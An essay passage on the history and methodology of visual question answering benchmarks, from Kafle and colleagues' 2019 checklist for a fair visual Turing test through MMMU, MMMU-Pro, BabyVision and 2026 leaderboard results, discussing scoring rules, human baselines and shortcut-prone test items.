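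Models also gained the abilities that earlier tests had shown they lacked. They failed to compare two objects in 2016 but could do it in 2017. Alibaba's text-reading component raised its system's score by about a point and gave it a useful skill, such as reading the number on a bus. The clock reader was a narrower gain. Its makers added it because the benchmark contained questions about clocks, and it does not help a model read a thermometer.

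Scores in this period reflected real progress, but on the kinds of question each test contained. On new tests with different kinds of question, such as AdVQA and Winoground, much of the models' apparent lead over people disappeared.

Researchers have continued to replace old tests. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) examined 23,250 items from 18 widely used benchmarks and found that twelve current models, from small to large, averaged more than 90% accuracy on about half of them. They removed these and other unsuitable items and offered the remaining 7,262 as a benchmark "for 2027", on which the best model scored 66.8%.

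The problem of the red cube also persists. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, a 2026 conference paper by Peng, Uselis and colleagues, examines new methods based on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. Reported scores on tests of how models combine words had risen with each new method. Peng and colleagues found that accuracy on synthetic pictures fell steadily as fewer of the combinations in the test had appeared in training.

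## 2019 onward: what a fair test would require

Each new benchmark corrected a fault in an older one, but none corrected every fault. In a 2019 review, Kafle and colleagues collected the faults that researchers had found and listed what a proper visual Turing test would need. They argued that biased data, weak scoring and shortcuts made machines appear to rival people when they did not.

Kafle and colleagues trace the bias to regularities in the world, the people who write the questions, and photographers. People who post pictures online tend to favour the same poses and viewpoints, so a program may do well on such pictures and fail on one taken from an unusual angle.

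Plain accuracy hides much of this because it counts every question equally, and easy questions are the most common. In *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, Kafle and Kanan (2017) calculated that a 15% improvement on questions beginning with "is" or "are" would raise the overall score on the VQA dataset by more than five points. Answering every "why" and "where" question correctly would raise it by only 4.1 points.

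Kafle and colleagues' review gives an example of a shortcut from a task in which a program reads a description and draws a box around the object described. One program drew the same box for "gray truck on the right", "blue truck on the right" and the single word "right". In another experiment, researchers found the correct candidate boxes for over 86% of the descriptions without giving the program the descriptions. The review borrows the term "horse", after Clever Hans, for systems like these that appear to solve a problem but do not.

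The review overstates its case when it says that results on the first photograph datasets quickly rivalled people's. In 2017, Kafle and Kanan put the best programs at nearly 70% on the VQA dataset, against 83% for people. The machines that had outscored people by 2019 did so on CLEVR and on automatic caption scores. On questions about photographs, the scores made programs look closer to people than they were, but programs still scored lower.

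### A score for each ability

Kafle and colleagues wanted a separate score for each skill. Kafle and Kanan had already tried this with TDIUC, a benchmark that sorts over 1.6 million questions into 12 types, including counting ("How many horses are there?"), position ("What is to the left of the man on the sofa?"), and what objects are used for ("What object can be used to break glass?").

The types differ enormously in size. TDIUC has 657,134 questions about whether an object is present and 521 about what objects are for, so plain accuracy barely registers the second group. Kafle and Kanan therefore calculated accuracy for each type and averaged the 12 results. They also reported the harmonic mean,

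H = n ÷ (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₙ)

where a₁ to aₙ are the accuracies on the n types. A program that scores 90% on one type and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%, so it cannot make up for a serious weakness by doing well elsewhere.

A fair test would also correct for common answers. In TDIUC, "two" is the answer to over 35% of the counting questions, so a program that always answers "two" would score over 35% on them. If accuracy is instead calculated separately for each of the 16 possible numbers and then averaged, the same program scores about 6%.

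| Program | Plain accuracy | Average over types | Harmonic mean over types | Average over types, each answer counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 62.74% | 39.31% | 25.93% | 21.46% |
| Simple network with question and image | 81.07% | 60.87% | 42.80% | 31.36% |
| Neural Module Networks | 79.56% | 62.59% | 51.87% | 34.00% |
| Design that won the 2016 challenge | 81.86% | 67.90% | 60.47% | 42.24% |
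| RAU, which answers in several steps | 84.26% | 67.81% | 59.00% | 41.04% |

RAU has the highest plain accuracy but does not lead on any other measure. The simple network beats Neural Module Networks only on plain accuracy, because it does well on the question types with the most questions. The 2016 winner's design scored 85.54% at naming kinds of object, such as the kind of furniture in a room, but 23.22% when rare answers counted as much as common ones.

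Averaging over types has its own drawback, because each question's weight then depends on how the dataset's makers defined the types. One question about breaking glass now weighs as much as about 1,260 questions about whether something is present. Kafle and colleagues admitted that nobody had a clearly best way to divide up the skills.

### What guessing is worth

A fair test would also compare a program's score with what it could get by shallow guessing. In the VQA dataset, the answer to 79% of questions that begin "Is there a" is "yes". A program that gets 80% of them right does barely better than one that always answers "yes", though 80% would be impressive on questions like "What is written on the sign?"

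Kafle and colleagues proposed a simple kind of test item that is hard to pass by guessing. A program receives a set of words, such as "red" and "car", and must highlight everything in the picture that fits all of them. The picture always contains distractors, such as a blue car and a red postbox, so picking out the most prominent object does not work. Adding distractors makes a lucky guess less likely, and the scoring can account for this.

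They did not give a general formula for the comparison. As an illustration, one could measure how much of the distance between guessing and human performance a model has covered:

adjusted score = (model − blind) ÷ (human − blind)

On the VQA dataset, the best early program scored about 58%, the best blind program about 50%, and people about 83%. The best early program therefore had 70% of the human score, but it covered only 24% of the gap between the blind program and people (8 of 33 points).

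The result depends heavily on whether the baseline is the score of people or of a trained program answering without the image. If it were the 41% that people scored, the program being tested would have covered 17 of the 42 points between the baseline and the human score with the image, or 40%. The adjustment is also unstable when that gap is small. If people score 85 and a blind program 80, lowering a model's raw score from 84 to 83 lowers its adjusted score from 80% to 60%.

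A model that equals the human score gets 100% whatever the blind baseline is, so the adjustment would have lowered the early scores but not affected Alibaba's 2021 claim of human parity.

Some benchmarks use a cruder relative of this formula. *MuseBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test about audiovisual art, subtracts only what random guessing would earn. For a question with K options,

score = (a − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K)

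where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With four options, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses a third of a point, so random guessing averages zero. This lets testers combine questions with different numbers of options. It still gives a blind program credit for beating chance, which matters when some current models score well on image questions with the images removed.

### Questions with no answer

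If a photograph contains no horse, the only correct answer to "What color is the horse?" is that the question does not apply. Kafle and colleagues reported that programs would answer "brown" with great confidence, and they wanted every benchmark to include such absurd questions.

The TDIUC dataset has 366,654 absurd questions, which ask about objects that aren't in the picture. To make them, Kafle and Kanan listed the objects missing from each picture, then took questions about those objects from elsewhere in the dataset. Because the same question can be sensible for one picture and absurd for another, a program should have to look at the picture to tell which it is.

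Adding absurd questions did not quite work. The blind program answered 96.71% of them correctly, because it had learnt that certain questions were usually absurd. When those same questions were sensible, it got 6.77% right. The 2016 winner's design got 68.83% of the sensible versions right, so it could often tell the two cases apart. Training on absurd questions also damaged a simple program's other abilities. Its accuracy at recognising activities was 48.55% without them and 24.16% with them. Testers therefore need to report how often a model rejects absurd questions alongside how often it correctly answers the same questions when they are sensible.

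Absurd questions have a correct answer, so "I don't know" suits other cases, such as a question about a number plate that is too blurred to read. A model scored on plain accuracy loses nothing by guessing the number, so one trained to score well will always guess. Kafle and colleagues wanted systems to be able to say "I don't know" and scores to take confidence into account, but left the details open.

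Some school examinations take marks off for wrong answers, and the same method would work here. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − c(1 − p)

from answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). If a wrong answer costs one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If it costs three, the threshold is 75%. The penalty should depend on the use, since a wrong guess about a medicine bottle does more harm than one about a cat. People would have to take the test under the same penalty, and they differ in how willing they are to guess.

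### New combinations, new wordings and false difficulty

A person who knows what purple and dogs look like can recognise a purple dog without having seen one. Kafle and colleagues wanted tests to include many items of this kind, which a model can work out from its training but cannot match to any single example. They thought a model's accuracy should ideally not drop at all on such items. The programs of 2017 were far from this, as their drop in accuracy on CLEVR's red cubes shows.

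The wording of a question should not affect the answer either. "How many birds are there?" and "What is the number of birds?" have the same answer for any picture, but Kafle and colleagues found that models often changed their answers when the phrasing changed. They suggested generating variants automatically by swapping in synonyms, joining questions or negating them. Negation is especially useful because it reverses the right answer to a yes-or-no question. A model that says yes to both "Is there a cat?" and "Is there no cat?" has answered at least one of them without understanding it.

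Other questions are easier than they look. A program can answer "Is there a black cat sitting between the sofa and the table?" without checking colour or position if the picture contains only one cat, and it is black and sits there. Kafle and colleagues wanted scoring to allow for this. CLEVR's makers could do it because they had a complete record of every scene. For photographs, someone would have to make that record, or find a second picture with a white cat between the sofa and the table.

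The last requirement is that questions have unambiguous answers. The VQA dataset's question "Would you like to fly in that?" would fail, because workers split four to six. Kafle and Kanan imported questions from that dataset only when at least five of the ten workers agreed on the answer. They wrote left-and-right questions only for objects at similar heights that did not overlap much, and dropped above-and-below questions because the results were unreliable.

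The most debatable requirement is that people agree on the answers to a test's questions. They disagree most about "why" questions, which come closest to asking what is going on in a scene. A benchmark that drops every disputed question will be easy to mark but will barely test whether a model understands intentions or causes. Malinowski and Fritz kept disputed questions, which can show whether a model's range of answers resembles people's, though clear questions are better for testing whether it has a particular skill.

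### Posters and a decathlon

Kafle and colleagues also proposed building realistic scenes to testers' specifications, as CLEVR does with cubes and spheres. In their example, testers cut a figure out of one photograph and paste it as a poster into another where it does not belong. Most photographs of snowboarders show men on snow, so a program might learn to recognise the snow instead of the snowboarding, or assume the person is a man. A poster of a woman snowboarding, pasted onto an office wall, would reveal both errors.

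The method lets testers make unusual pictures easily and keep an exact record of what they added. It has two weaknesses that the review does not discuss. First, pasted figures may have odd edges or lighting, which a model could learn to spot. Second, "Is anyone snowboarding?" becomes ambiguous, because some people would say yes and others would say that it is only a poster. Asking "What is the woman in the poster doing?" removes the ambiguity but reveals that the picture contains a woman and a poster.

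Kafle and colleagues also made a larger proposal, a "decathlon" that would combine many different tasks in one benchmark, though they did not list ten. They took the idea from DecaNLP, which presents all its language tasks as questions and answers, but they wanted the form of the tasks to vary as well. For one picture of a cat, a model might have to answer "What color is the cat?", give the colour of an object that the tester marks with a box, and draw its own box in reply to "Show me the red cat." They also wanted to measure whether learning one task helped a model with the others.

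In 2019 researchers tested most programs on a single task. Models that can attempt almost any question about an image are now common, and Yuan and colleagues tested twelve of them in 2026 on items from 18 benchmarks. But combining benchmarks does not remove their faults. Kafle and colleagues wanted the decathlon to include unanswerable questions, near-identical pictures with different answers, and the same question in several wordings.

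### Fairness between people and machines

The requirements so far guard against giving a machine too much credit, but a fair comparison must also avoid giving it too little. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses a distinction from psychology between competence, which is what a creature knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at puppet shows in which an object floats without support. They seem to know that things fall but to lack the muscle control to act on that knowledge.

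The same distinction sometimes confirms a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. Nim learnt some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

Firestone proposed three ways to apply this to machines. One is to give machines human limits. Researchers can make a program misread a photograph by changing it in ways too small for people to notice. Some of these changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display, so a person never receives them, and the program's error need not reflect a deep difference between human and machine vision. When one team altered photographs of cats to fool programs that processed images through a model of the human retina,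 the cats acquired features that looked doglike to people too, and people who were shown the photographs briefly called them dogs.

Another way to make the test fair is to give people the same limits as machines. Some image classifiers label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they must choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same pattern and a few of the same labels, people chose the machine's label more often than expected by chance.

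The remaining approach is to adapt the task separately to people and machines. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch is below a certain size. Earlier tests had found only a gradual decline in machines, but those tests used patches that researchers had chosen for people. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, chose the patches by testing the machine instead, and found that the reported difference disappeared.

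Firestone's example of a difference that survives such checks was judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine networks had done no better than chance, or barely better, and he took this as a sign of a deep difference between networks and people. But Funke and colleagues soon trained a network that had already learnt from a large collection of photographs, and with 28,000 examples it reached high accuracy on all 23 problems in the set, including those about sameness. People need only a few examples, but they have a lifetime of visual experience, so even the difference in learning speed is hard to interpret.

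Funke and colleagues also describe a misleadingly high machine score. They asked people and a network whether a picture contained a closed outline. People scored 88.39% and the network 99.95%. When the researchers changed the thickness or colour of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while people did as well with white lines as with black ones. A second network that could see only small patches still scored close to 90% on the original pictures, since the end of a short line was often enough to show that an outline was open.

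For a benchmark of questions about images, fairness comes down to practical details:

- *Instructions.* If people get practice items and an explanation of the answer format, the model should get them too.
- *Time.* Funke and colleagues point out that many programs have no equivalent of viewing time, so testers have to state and justify how long people may look at each picture.
- *Image resolution.* Both should receive the same detail. A small label may be legible in the file and illegible on a worker's laptop.
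- *Tools.* If a model may crop and enlarge the picture, people need a zoom button.

Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision*, question whether treating people and networks equally should mean literally repeating the human experiment. Their test covers ten basic properties of human sight, such as how the brightness of a grey patch seems to change with its background. To measure a network's sensitivity to colours, testers could adjust lights of different wavelengths until its responses match, as they do with people, or they could use lights of equal energy and measure how much each one changes the response, which is simpler for a machine. Vila-Tomás and colleagues leave the choice open.

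The human score also depends on which people are tested. Firestone observes that a small child, despite having a human brain, would probably do badly on Brain-Score, which rates how closely machines resemble human brains and behaviour. A radiologist and a paid online worker would set very different baselines for questions about X-rays.

Combining people's answers changes the baseline as well. CLEVR's human score came from the majority answer of three workers, while the VQA dataset's came from individuals. Suppose each of three people answers a yes/no question correctly 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority answer is right with probability

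0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

If individual people score below 90% on a test and a group of them scores above it, a machine that scores 90% beats the individuals and loses to the group. On VQA v2, Alibaba had 46 models vote, which gave them a group's advantage over individual people. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) proposed a more careful way to measure human performance in such comparisons.

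### How a benchmark can understate a machine

Researchers have paid much less attention to faults in the human score than to faults in machines. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Critics who say that a person would never make a certain mistake often have not checked whether people make it.

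The answer key can also be wrong. Kafle and Kanan generated many of their questions from earlier researchers' labels, and found that one of their two sources labelled some objects twice and others not at all. If nobody labelled a truck in the background, the key may say there is no truck, and a model that correctly reports one will be marked wrong. When 5% of a key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%. A higher score would suggest the model had learnt the key's mistakes.

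A low score may reflect a program's training rather than the limits of its design. Kafle and Kanan took the 2016 challenge winner, trained on the VQA dataset and a similar collection, and asked it whether objects were present. It correctly answered 86.3% of the questions whose answer was "yes" but only 11.2% of those whose answer was "no". After training on balanced questions, the same design scored 95.02% and 92.26%. The first program's flaw was real and would have affected its users, but it was not evidence that programs of that kind could not learn to recognize when an object was missing.

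Exact matching also understates machines' performance, because it gives no credit for near-synonyms. Even with multiple choice, a computer has to work out which option the model chose. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, examined the scoring code of eight published benchmarks and ran it on the answers of five vision-language models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

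In one benchmark, a model asked whether an industrial part was defective replied "The object is a nail." The scoring code picked the option spelled most like this sentence, which was "Yes", and marked the reply correct. In other benchmarks, the code picks an option at random or assumes "yes" when it can't find an answer in the reply. On the first benchmark, two of the five models often gave rambling replies, and their accuracy depended on which rule the scoring code used to pick an option.

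| Model | Closest spelling | No answer found counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 74.1% | 52.2% |

Neither column is accurate. Hasan and Lwowski had people who didn't know the correct answers read 110 of the replies that lacked a clear option letter. Only 23% of these replies gave a definite answer, yet the closest-spelling rule marked 72% correct. The stricter rule scored the models too low, because it gave no credit to the 17% of replies that stated the right answer in words, such as "No."

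The other three models answered with a clear letter and scored the same under both rules, so the problem mostly disappears for strong models. It can return when models write out their reasoning before answering. One such model's accuracy changed by 9.5 points depending on which letter in its text the scorer took as the answer. Hasan and Lwowski recommend that benchmarks report how often models fail to give a usable answer and publish results under at least two scoring rules.

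### Would anything ever pass?

A test that met every requirement would be expensive. In the first version of their review, Kafle and colleagues called building such benchmarks a "monumental task". The workers who wrote questions for AdVQA spent about four minutes on each one that a model answered incorrectly. At that pace, writing eight versions of 10,000 items would take more than 5,000 hours, not counting the time to check them and collect a human baseline. Pictures of unusual things are also hard to find, and spending more would not solve that.

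Researchers also have not agreed on when a machine would pass. Kafle and colleagues set requirements for the test but no pass mark, so a critic can always respond to a high score by pointing to a safeguard the test lacked. If critics could keep adding safeguards without limit, the claim that machines do not understand images would be impossible to refute.

People might also fail a strict visual Turing test. Such a test might count an item as solved only if someone gets all eight versions right, including the rephrased, absurd and recombined ones. A person who gets each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would then solve about 66% of the items. A machine with the same score would look weak to anyone who expected people to score close to 100%. Testers can avoid this by giving people every version of each item, and by setting the scoring rule and measuring the human score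 before any machine takes the test.

### The checklist and the 2015 query engine

Geman and colleagues built their query engine four years before this list appeared. It fully met three of the items below, partly because it left out ordinary language.

| Requirement | Example item | Did the 2015 query engine meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each ability | Report counting and colour separately | Partly: its four question types allow separate scores |
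| Comparison with shallow guessing | "Is there a dog?", where "yes" is usually right | Yes: it selected questions with nearly even odds |
| Absurd or unanswerable questions | "What color is the horse?" with no horse in the picture | No: it asked about an object's properties only after establishing that the object was there |
| New combinations of known concepts | A purple dog | No: it tended to drop questions about unusual things |
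| Rephrased questions | "How many birds are there?" and "What is the number of birds?" | No: its questions had one fixed form |
| Allowance for trivial items | A question about a black cat when there is only one cat | Partly: it preferred questions with fewer attributes |
| Unambiguous answers | Leave out "Would you like to fly in that?" | Yes: the operator rejected ambiguous questions |
| Credit for "I don't know" | The number on a blurred number plate | No: it accepted only yes or no |
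| People tested under the same conditions | Same instructions, time, image detail and tools | No: its makers published no human score |
| Scoring that recognises a right answer in any form | "No." in place of the letter B | Yes: every answer was a plain yes or no |

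## 2023 to 2026: exam scores rise faster than basic perception

In 2023 CogVLM, a vision-language model, scored 85% on VQA v2, where people score just under 81%. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) cited this result in arguing that tests of everyday knowledge had become too easy, and tested models on university-level exam questions instead. Models started far below students on these exams and overtook them in about two years. Over the same period, other researchers found that models that did well on the exams did far worse than people at following a line through a tangle or counting stacked blocks.

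### MMMU: university questions with figures

The MMMU benchmark has 11,550 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks. They cover 30 subjects in six fields, including medicine, business and engineering, and the pictures include photographs, maps, sheet music, chemical structures and medical scans. About 94% of the questions are multiple choice. To limit contamination, Yue and colleagues told the students who gathered the questions to prefer those without the answer next to the question.

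MMMU is a benchmark meant to track progress towards "Expert AGI", a proposed level of AI that performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a broad range of tasks. The MMMU paper argues that an Expert AGI system would have to do well on the benchmark, but that doing well would not prove a system had reached that level.

The human baseline comes from 90 final-year college students, three per subject, who each answered 30 questions in their own subject. They could use their textbooks but not the internet. Yue and colleagues report 76.2% for the worst experts, 82.6% for the middle ones and 88.6% for the best. Since each student answered questions in only one subject, the 88.6% presumably combines the scores of the best student in each of the 30 subjects. A model has to answer the questions in all 30. A chemistry student would do much worse on the music questions, so a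 model that matches this baseline knows far more than any one of the students did.

| First results on the MMMU test questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 59% |
| GPT-4V | 55.7% |
| Best open models at the time | about 34% |
| GPT-4, question only | 33.8% |
| Random guessing | 23.9% |

Without the pictures, GPT-4 did as well as the best open models did with them, and it got 53% of the humanities and social sciences questions right.

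Yue and colleagues then had experts identify the causes of 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes. The experts attributed 35% to misreading the picture, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to bad reasoning. In one case, GPT-4V detected the double circles in a computer science diagram but lacked the information that they mark an "accept state", where the machine in the diagram accepts its input.

These shares allow a rough estimate of how far a score can rise without better vision. GPT-4V got 44.3% of the questions wrong. A later model that still misread every picture GPT-4V had misread, but made none of its other mistakes, would score

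55.7 + 0.65 × 44.3 ≈ 84.5%

The estimated score is above that of the middle experts. The estimate comes from a small sample, and a single mistake can have two causes. It still shows that most of the gap between GPT-4V and a good student came from knowledge and reasoning, where language models were improving quickly for other reasons.

### MMMU-Pro and the questions that did not need a picture

One MMMU question reads "Label the five stages of a bacteriophage infection in the figure." Each option matches the letters A to E to stage names, and only the first option lists the stages in the order they happen. Llama-3-70B, a text-only language model, replied that it could not see the figure but chose the first option anyway. It was right, because diagrams usually label stages in order.

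Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *MMMU-Pro* to exclude questions that models can answer without the picture. They had four language models each try every question ten times without the picture, and removed any question that at least three of the models got right more than five times. From the rest they drew 60 questions per subject and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. Another AI model drafted the extra options, and people checked them in two rounds. This left 1,730 questions. They then made a second copy of each question as a screenshot or a photograph of a screen, so that a model has to read the question from the image. The overall score is the average of the two formats.

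GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, lost points at each step.

| Version | GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Original MMMU validation questions | 69.1% |
| Filtered questions, four options | 64.7% |
| Filtered questions, up to ten options | 54.0% |
| The same questions inside a screenshot or photo | 49.7% |

The extra options cost the most, and fewer lucky guesses explain only part of that. Random guessing earns 24.9% with four options and 12.8% with the longer lists. Suppose GPT-4o knew the answer to a share k of the questions and guessed the rest. Then

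k + (1 − k) × 0.249 = 0.647

which makes k about 0.53. With the longer lists it should have scored about 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.128, or 59%. It scored 54%. Probably it had been getting some questions right by ruling out implausible options, and the new wrong answers were harder to rule out.

The human scores for MMMU-Pro are estimates, because a new round of expert testing would have cost too much. Yue and colleagues reused the students' 2023 answers. They kept the result where a student had written out the working, and otherwise replaced the answer with a random pick from the longer list of options. This gives 73.0%, 80.8% and 85.4% for the worst, middle and best experts. They also assumed that people would do equally well from a screenshot, which seems safe.

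The filter will probably become outdated sooner than the rest of the design. It removed the questions that the language models of 2024 could guess, and a stronger model may be able to guess more.

### Past the best students

For *MMMU Pro*, the testing company Vals AI ran 93 models on the easier four-option format, where the best experts score an estimated 88.6%.

| Model | Score with four options |
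|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) | 88.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 90.6% |

Scores rose by more than 23 points in the first 15 months and by three points in the next ten months. By September 2026 the top 16 models were within 3.3 points of each other, and Vals AI stopped running the test on new models.

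Qwen 3.5 Plus has the lowest score on the list, 22.8%, which is below what random guessing would earn. Qwen 3.5 Flash, from the same family, scored 81.9%. The low score almost certainly comes from a failed run or misread answers, a kind of fault that Hasan and Lwowski found in other scoring code.

Scores depend a good deal on the test format. Kimi (2026), the AI brand of the Chinese company Moonshot, published a table in July 2026 that follows the official MMMU-Pro rules. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 81.2% there and 89.3% at Vals AI. So in July the best models were still a little below the best human experts on the harder version, who are estimated to score 85.4%, though above the middle ones. By late 2026 the best models had passed that estimate. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%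 on its *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* leaderboard.

### Circles, lines and hidden words

In *Vision Language Models Are Blind* (2024), Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues gave leading models puzzles made of a few simple shapes, which required no outside knowledge. The models often could not tell whether two circles overlapped, how many times two lines crossed, or which letter of a word was circled.

The Turing Eye Test, from 2025, uses harder pictures. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe its 490 images. Some contain words that turn into a detailed scene when magnified, and others show letters on curved surfaces, like the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The rest are colour-blindness plates made of dots, or several Chinese characters fused into one. Gao and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Almost all scored zero on every kind of picture, and the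 best single result was 2.5%. Even when a model had 32 attempts at each question and needed only one correct answer, no score went above 5%.

Gao and colleagues blame the way these models work. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and the language part of the model reasons from those numbers. Encoders mostly learn by matching pictures to text, so they tend to keep what people put into words and lose the rest. If the encoder produces nearly the same numbers for a picture of two lines that cross and a picture of two lines that just miss, the language part will give the same answer for both, and one of the answers will be wrong no matter how long the model reasons.

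They tested this by retraining different parts of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on pictures of the same kinds.

| Part retrained | Hidden words | Letters on curved surfaces | Colour plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language part only | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Image encoder only | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |

This is good evidence that the weakness was in the encoder. It is weaker evidence for Gao and colleagues' larger claim that models which look first and reason afterwards cannot solve such tasks, because a model of that design solved most of them after training. They reply that the gains did not carry over to tasks with a different visual style, so the encoder had learnt particular patterns and not a general skill.

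### BabyVision

The Turing Eye Test uses pictures designed to be awkward. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, looked for tasks that small children can do. They used textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development to choose about 100 example pictures, then collected about 4,000 similar ones from the web. They dropped pictures that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a step-by-step solution for each remaining picture, and two experts had to agree on the answer and solution before a question was included.

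BabyVision, a benchmark released in January 2026, has 388 questions of 22 types in four groups: telling similar things apart, following lines, understanding space, and continuing patterns. About a third are multiple choice, and the rest need a short answer.

Sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree answered all 388 questions and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro had scored 92.8% on MMMU, above the best students.

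| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow lines that cross | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Find the way through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Count stacked blocks, including hidden ones | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Find the identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Choose the view from a given direction | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |

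The models did best on tasks that can mostly be solved with a rule stated in words, such as the logical patterns, and worst on tasks that depend on exact shape or on tracking one item among many.

One question shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each connected by a tangled line to a blue, yellow or green bin. The task is to match each item to its bin. The cup goes to blue, the newspaper to yellow and the apple core to green. Gemini wrote that the cup's line goes left, curves down along the outside, runs along the bottom and comes up to green. It matched the apple core to blue and gave the newspaper the remaining bin, yellow. It had moved from one line to another at a crossing, which swapped the answers for the cup and the apple core. Random guessing would get all three right one time in six.

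Chen and colleagues explain such mistakes much as Gao and colleagues do. A person's eye stays on a line through a crossing. A model that turns the line into a list of directions has to choose a branch at each crossing, and the list doesn't identify which branch continues the original line.

The benchmark is best known for its comparison with children, which needs more caution than the one with adults. Twenty children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12 took a short version with 20 questions in a single 45-minute lesson. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, a difference of about four questions. Chen and colleagues point out that the children all came from one school. The results show that the models were far below adult level, but they don't support a reading as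 precise as "between three and six years old".

Many of these tasks are easier to answer by drawing than in words, so Chen and colleagues also had image generators mark the answer on the picture, for example by tracing the path through a maze. The best generator got 18.3% of 280 such questions right, and none solved any of the mazes.

### Six months and a programming language later

Kimi's table from July 2026 includes BabyVision scores for models that could write and run Python programs while working on a question.

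| Model, with Python | BabyVision |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% |

The gap between the best model and adults shrank from 44 points to less than four in half a year. Claude Opus's score rose from 14.2% to 81.2% between versions 4.5 and 4.8.

Some of this improvement may not come from better vision. Chen and colleagues released the questions in January, so later models could have seen them in training, and other developers could train on similar ones. Several of BabyVision's creators also work at Moonshot, which published the July scores. The biggest difference is the use of Python. A program can crop and enlarge part of a picture, which is fair, since people can lean closer to the page. But it can also trace the line from the plastic cup by following pixels of one colour, or solve a maze by trying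 every path, so the model never has to see the line as a person does.

For BabyVision the table has no scores without Python. It has both for four other tests, including these two.

| Test | Claude Fable 5 | With Python | GPT-5.6 Sol | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 81.2% | 86.5% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| ZeroBench, at least one of five attempts right | 23% | 46% | 17% | 35% |

Python added a few points on the exam questions and doubled the scores on ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles chosen to be too hard for the models of early 2025. BabyVision's tasks look more like these puzzles than the exam questions, so Python probably accounts for a large part of the gain on BabyVision. None of the five models scored above 60% on PerceptionBench, Moonshot's in-house test of basic visual skills.

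Gao and colleagues argue that tools do not solve the perception problem, because the model still reasons in text. They compare a model with tools to a blind poet with a better pen. The comparison fits a program that returns a list of coordinates, but it fits less well when a tool returns an enlarged image and the model looks again. Some of the best results now come from this second approach.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has detailed records of models doing this. The benchmark has 161 questions about scientific images, and every model gets tools for running code and inspecting pictures. One question shows a gel, a slab that separates proteins by weight, with heavier ones higher up. The model has to find the protein spot numbered 22 and read its weight in kilodaltons off the scale at the side. The correct range is 40 to 50.

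GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture four times, looked at it and answered correctly in six steps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 steps. It measured the marks on the scale, drew guide lines and raised the contrast, then calculated about 48.7 for the spot and 53 for the printed number "22" beside it. Grok 4.7 took 27 steps and looked at 20 versions of the picture, then answered 50 to 70. It seems to have read the position of the printed number instead of the faint spot, a mistake that no tool would have detected.

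A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all three of its runs. On this measure, Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026 with 64%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 63%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, though Sonnet used its tools 3.6 times as often. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved about three quarters of the questions at least once, the same as GPT-6 Astra, but only 45% in all three runs. Someone who uses a model to read a gel normally asks once, so they cannot tell whether the model would answer correctly every time.

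### Humanity's Sixth Sense

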